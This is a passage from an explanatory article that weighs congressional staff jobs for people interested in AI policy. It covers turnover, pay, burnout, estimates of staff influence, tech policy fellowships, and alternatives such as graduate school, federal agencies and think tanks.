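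The result is a burst of hiring, with thousands of jobs to fill, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*. The U.S. House of Representatives runs a résumé bank for newly elected members' offices, with a separate version for each party. The House warns on its *New Member Resume Bank* page that employment is at-will, meaning an office can dismiss staff at any time, and that applicants must pay their own moving costs.

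Committees are hiring too, now that Democrats are about to take them over. Much of the demand is for lawyers to investigate the Trump administration, according to Macagnone, and Congress has not yet set the committees' budgets. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Job Opportunities* (2025), a page updated the day after the election, advertises for counsels and professional staff to work on policy and legislation as well as investigations. People who want to draft AI bills will have more committee jobs to apply for than in an ordinary year, but they will compete with experienced Democratic staff and former agency employees.

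### What Congress loses

When experienced staff leave, Congress loses people who know how to get a bill through it. Furnas and LaPira found that staff who had worked there longer knew more about procedure and important policy topics, regardless of their assignments. Some of that difference may arise because knowledgeable people are more likely to stay, but staff very likely learn from experience too. Roughly a third of legislative staff had not yet served through a full two-year Congress. Members who can't get an answer from their own staff rely more on lobbyists, many of whom are former congressional staff.

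Turnover also takes up the time of the staff who remain. Omar Awan, who spent more than 22 years in the House's administrative office and analysed staff salaries there, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that turnover has hidden effects, including more training, lost expertise and reduced legislative capacity (*Testimony of Omar Awan*, 2026). He argued that offices still set pay and staffing year by year, without a reliable benchmark for predicting where they were likely to lose people.

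AI legislation is especially vulnerable to these losses this winter. Bills that have not become law expire when the old Congress ends in January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The text can be reused, but a new staffer may not know why the last one chose a particular definition, which company objected to it, or what the other party's staff had agreed to accept.

New staff can bring knowledge that Congress lacks, which is one reason lawmakers are encouraging former agency employees to apply. Someone who has run a federal testing programme may spot problems in an AI bill that a career staffer would miss. New hires will still need time to learn how Congress works, and the staff best able to teach them may be among those leaving.

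## How career advisers weigh the drawbacks against influence

80,000 Hours recommends congressional jobs to people who would be good at them, despite the pay, hours and turnover. It argues that staff can influence policy early in their careers and that the experience leads to better policy jobs later. Both claims are plausible, but the most striking figures for influence come from a few interviews.

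### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, the oldest of the three main texts, is the undated profile with the 2013 salaries mentioned earlier. It covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The drawbacks it lists are long hours under pressure, a career that depends on political conditions, low pay and having to work on policies you disagree with. It does not list burnout. The profile describes Congress as a good first job for graduates who should probably aim for the executive branch in the long run, and it ranks a top policy master's degree above most entry-level jobs on the Hill.

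In its November 2025 guide, which is about AI, 80,000 Hours puts more weight on how quickly staff can advance. It warns that weeks of 60 hours or more are common when Congress is in session and that entry-level staff are "notoriously underpaid", but it also says a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. It values these jobs highly for "career capital", its term for the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help a person have more impact later. It says three years on the Hill often signals more practical knowledge of policy than three years at a think tank.

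In its newer profile of AI policy work in government, written before the November midterms, 80,000 Hours gives burnout its own heading among the downsides. It attributes burnout to long hours, low job security and turnover, which forces people to keep rebuilding relationships with new colleagues and bosses. It also warns that a well-meaning person could do harm, for example by tying AI safety to one political camp. Although the newer profile lists more drawbacks than the older one, it repeats the same recommendation word for word, saying that for someone well suited to the work, it may be the best way to have a social impact.

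### How much influence staff have

Staff have influence partly because members are too busy to do the work themselves. Members spend an estimated quarter of their time on policy, according to the two-part guide to Congress on the Effective Altruism Forum. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Julie Chon, a former banker on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. Chon found two experts who favoured strict regulation of derivatives and had them brief senators and staff. The committee's draft bill, written soon afterwards, had a strong section on derivatives, and such rules became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

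In the older profile, 80,000 Hours also tried to estimate this influence in dollars. It had heard of several occasions when a single appropriations committee staffer raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. A senior government employee thought that an extra $100 million for great government programmes was worth about as much as $50 million for similarly promising programmes elsewhere. 80,000 Hours compared this with foundation programme officers, who influence up to $10–20 million a year, and concluded that committee staff could probably influence more.

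There are several reasons to discount this. 80,000 Hours interviewed only four people for the profile: a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of whom had been a staffer. People remember their largest successes, and one memorable budget change is not comparable with the money a foundation officer handles every year. Some of the changes would have happened anyway. The 50 percent conversion is one person's judgment. 80,000 Hours admits there is little evidence on what staff contribute to legislation and that its conclusions could change.

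Suppose a newcomer has a 5 percent chance of reaching an appropriations job and influencing one such change, and that the change would have happened without them four times in five. The expected value then falls from $50 million to $500,000. These probabilities are invented, and slightly different ones would give a very different answer. Even so, $500,000 is more than twice the pay that the hypothetical AI company employee in the earlier example gave up over three years in a House office. The case for working in Congress can therefore still hold after a large discount, provided the money goes to good programmes.

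The estimate is harder to apply to AI. Federal departments spent about $69 million on national AI research institutes in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, so a $100 million change would be bigger than the entire programme. Most staff who work on AI bills are also not appropriators. Staff on other committees have less control over money but can direct what an agency does, which might matter more for AI and is hard to value in dollars.

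The profile's other evidence is indirect. One study it cites found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. 80,000 Hours infers that serving staff, who have the same relationships, have similar or greater influence. But the study shows that clients will pay for access to a senator, and a staffer with excellent access may still be unable to change the senator's mind. A doctoral dissertation by Sara Hagedorn found that even the most junior staff suggest policy ideas to members. However, Hagedorn interviewed only staff, who may overrate their own influence, and counted influence on any policy, however unimportant.

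Much of a staffer's influence may come from preventing harm. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) reports that federal employees said they had more often done good by preventing unintentionally harmful policies than by making remarkably good things happen. 80,000 Hours could not vet their stories. If the same is true in Congress, a staffer could do a lot of good by getting a badly worded definition taken out of an AI bill, though outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

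### What staff say about the work

Accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum describe problems that better pay and shorter hours would not fix. One former staffer quoted in the two-part guide found colleagues idealistic and hard-working at best, but "uptight, cutthroat, not that smart, and narcissistic" at worst. The staffer eventually left because of the culture, but had learned a lot and moved on to a great job.

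Another Forum post summarises talks by about a dozen policy professionals. One of them, a congressional staffer, said that partisanship is what usually wears people out, because they work hard on something and then see it fail, sometimes at the last moment. One policy failed after a few years of work because the broadcaster Alex Jones started talking about it. The speakers generally agreed that most policy work makes little difference compared with what would have happened anyway, and that a few opportunities account for most of a person's impact. Someone who needs regular signs of progress will probably find this difficult, even with a reasonable boss.

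In *Junior Congressional Staffer looking for guidance*, a junior Senate aide writing as AffectiveEltruism complained of spending hours every day moving files from one folder to another. The aide wanted to modernise how Congress works but did not know how to organise people to do it, and was staying only to give the idea a fair chance. One commenter recommended 80,000 Hours' career advisers.

A more encouraging post comes from someone who got an entry-level job after searching for three months, about 20 hours a week, mostly by asking people for introductions. The writer acknowledged that they could afford this because their parents had supported them through several unpaid internships and the search, and would help in an emergency once the writer was living on a congressional salary. Advice to be persistent is less useful to applicants who have to pay their own rent while they search.

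These few accounts are self-selected, and people who were content had less reason to write. They still show how much depends on temperament. The November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours suggests Congress for people who would thrive in a fast, social and political workplace that covers many subjects. The Forum guide advises anyone who likes to work in long, focused blocks to look elsewhere. Many people interested in AI safety come from research, where that way of working is normal.

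### Who lasts until promotion

Early influence benefits only staff who stay long enough to gain it. If staff stay 3.1 years on average and leave at a constant rate, whatever their seniority, the share of a starting group still there after *t* years is e^(−t/3.1), so about 28 percent of those remaining leave each year.

The 3.1-year figure probably measures time served so far, not the full length of a stay. If the departure rate is constant and the workforce stays the same size, the two averages are equal, so the ambiguity doesn't affect this calculation. A constant rate is doubtful, though, because some people probably arrive planning to leave soon while others plan to stay.

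If four in five newcomers stayed 1.5 years on average and the other fifth stayed five years, current staff would still have served about 3.1 years on average. The table compares the results with the time it takes to rise from staff assistant to legislative assistant.

| Years since starting | Promotion to legislative assistant | Still there: constant rate | Still there: two groups, all newcomers | Still there: longer-staying group only |
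|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fast for the House | 52% | 34% | 67% |
| 3 | Slow for the House, fast for the Senate | 38% | 22% | 55% |
| 5 | Slow for the Senate | 20% | 10% | 37% |

On the simple assumption, about 40% to 50% of House newcomers and 20% to 40% of Senate newcomers would last until the usual time of promotion. If newcomers are split into two groups, the odds are much worse for newcomers in general but better for those who mean to stay, so a committed person can reasonably expect to beat the average. But even committed staff lose their jobs if their member loses an election, and some who stay will never be promoted.

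The calculation also treats departures as unrelated to promotion. That is surely wrong, because staff who are about to be promoted have a reason to stay and those who have been passed over have a reason to leave. Lower turnover in the Senate should offset some of the longer wait there. The percentages are best read as a reason not to count on a promotion, since half of a staffer's colleagues may leave before they would receive one.

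### What people take with them

Time in Congress can still be useful to staffers who leave early. They know how bills move and whom to call, and because turnover is high, their former colleagues soon work all over Washington. Agencies, advocacy groups and think tanks value this knowledge and these contacts. The Forum guide draws on consultations with about 15 people with relevant experience. They disagreed on whether the direct impact or the later career benefits mattered more, but all thought the work could be highly valuable.

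Congressional experience helps less in a later career if someone leaves early. According to the guide, staff really start to build the experience that outside employers value once they reach mid-level jobs. A staff assistant who quits after a year will have learned how an office works and met some useful people, but may have no legislative work to describe. The experience also helps less outside Washington, because staff seldom publish under their own names and private employers may not understand what they did.

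Success stories can make the prospects look better than they are. 80,000 Hours mentions George Tenet, who started as a legislative assistant and later ran the Central Intelligence Agency. It also found that 102 of the 535 members of one recent Congress had once been congressional staff, but it estimates that a randomly chosen former staffer has a 1 in 330 chance of ever winning a seat.

### Choosing an office and trying it out

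The Forum guide's most useful advice for avoiding burnout is to choose a first job for the boss and colleagues more than for the subject. It says a job that covers AI is probably not worth taking if the boss seems unsupportive. Turnover helps staff who stay to change subjects. A legislative assistant who covers taxes, for example, can work with the colleague who covers AI and is well placed to take over the subject when that colleague leaves, as is likely.

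Applicants should ask how much responsibility junior staff get, since some offices let them run meetings and write legislation while others leave them little say. 80,000 Hours also suggests looking at a member's committee seats. Working in the personal office of a committee chair, for example, improves the chance of joining that committee's staff.

An internship is the way to try congressional work that requires the least commitment. Recent graduates sometimes intern for only one to three months while applying for permanent jobs, and places are easier to get in spring and autumn than in summer. Because of the tasks interns are given, they learn more about the culture than about legislative work.

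### Fellowships and their critics

A fellowship lets an experienced person try legislative work on better terms. The main programmes for people in technology are Horizon, TechCongress and the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

| Programme | Who it is for | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow, 2027 | Usually 3+ years of relevant work or a PhD | $130,000 |
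| Horizon senior fellow, 2027 | Usually 12+ years of work, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress, early career, 2027 | 2–6 years of experience, including graduate study | $78,000 a year, paid monthly |
| TechCongress, mid-career, 2026 | 8+ years of work or postgraduate study | $96,750 |
| AAAS | Science PhD, or engineering master's with experience | $75,000–100,000 (an old figure) |

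Horizon adds a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A Horizon fellow in a House personal office would earn about $50,000 more than the median legislative assistant there for similar work. That makes the year easier to afford, but staying on afterwards could mean a large pay cut. The early-career stipend in TechCongress' *the Congressional innovation Fellowship* is much closer to a normal salary. That fellowship runs from January to October, and the standard term pays $65,000 in total.

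TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says that passing a law during a fellowship is "honestly rare" and that success depends more on what fellows learn. About a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs. Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. The two results may be closer than they look, since a think tank job would count toward Horizon's figure.

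In 2023, critics objected to outside funding for fellows who advised Congress on AI. They feared the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain AI companies immediately. Horizon was the main target. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* reported that Horizon's first funder, Open Philanthropy, had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

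Horizon responds that it does not direct its fellows' work. The host organisation fully supervises fellows, who decide which hosts to approach. TechCongress requires its fellows to follow House and Senate ethics rules and to sign a conflict-of-interest statement that also covers their partners' finances.

These rules address the possibility of a funder giving a fellow instructions, but they do less about selection. A programme that chooses who gets training, introductions and a salary can affect which views are common among congressional AI staff without telling anyone what to write. Horizon also runs a careers website that 80,000 Hours recommends, so a newcomer could get advice, training and a salary from one small network. The critics have a point, but if fellowships disappeared, offices short of money and technical knowledge would lose useful help, and some might rely more on company lobbyists.

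### Congress or graduate school

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours advised that if the most important decisions about AI will come within three to five years, people should choose shorter or part-time master's degrees over long law degrees and doctorates. It also advised considering fellowships and congressional jobs. Counted from publication, that period ends between late 2028 and late 2030.

The House staff assistant in the earlier example, hired in January 2027, would be promoted to legislative assistant in 2029 or 2030. A student who starts a two-year master's in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2029, a law student in 2030, and a student on a six-year doctorate in 2033. On this timetable, working in Congress has a clear advantage over a doctorate but only a small one over a master's, because a master's graduate may be able to skip the junior jobs and only some staff assistants will stay long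 enough to be promoted.

80,000 Hours still thinks some preparation is worthwhile unless a person is confident that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) is fairly likely by 2027. More study makes less sense for someone who already has technical expertise. Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowships have closed, and TechCongress will not open applications for January 2028 until next summer. Congress is hiring now, so a regular staff job may be the faster way to start working there.

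### Agencies and think tanks

The Forum guide says that many people in Washington prefer federal agencies to Congress because agency staff have narrower subjects, expert colleagues, predictable hours and long-term job security. The guide predates 2025, when the Trump administration made deep cuts to the federal workforce and dismissed thousands of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a post and had the least protection. The administration also ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which 80,000 Hours' older profile had ranked above most congressional jobs for people finishing advanced degrees.

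Agency jobs are still less exposed to elections than those in a House office, and many still let staff specialise. But security is now a much weaker reason for a newcomer to prefer them, at least under this administration. 80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Those jobs better suit people who already have relevant experience.

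Think tanks offer more time to study one subject, and some have more moderate hours. But their staff are further from decisions and can't tell when anyone will use their work. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, said that if success meant getting policies implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time". Think tanks can still be a good place to start. Many junior congressional staff come from them, and Horizon's junior fellows can be placed only at think tanks, where they earn at a rate of $78,000 a year for six months.
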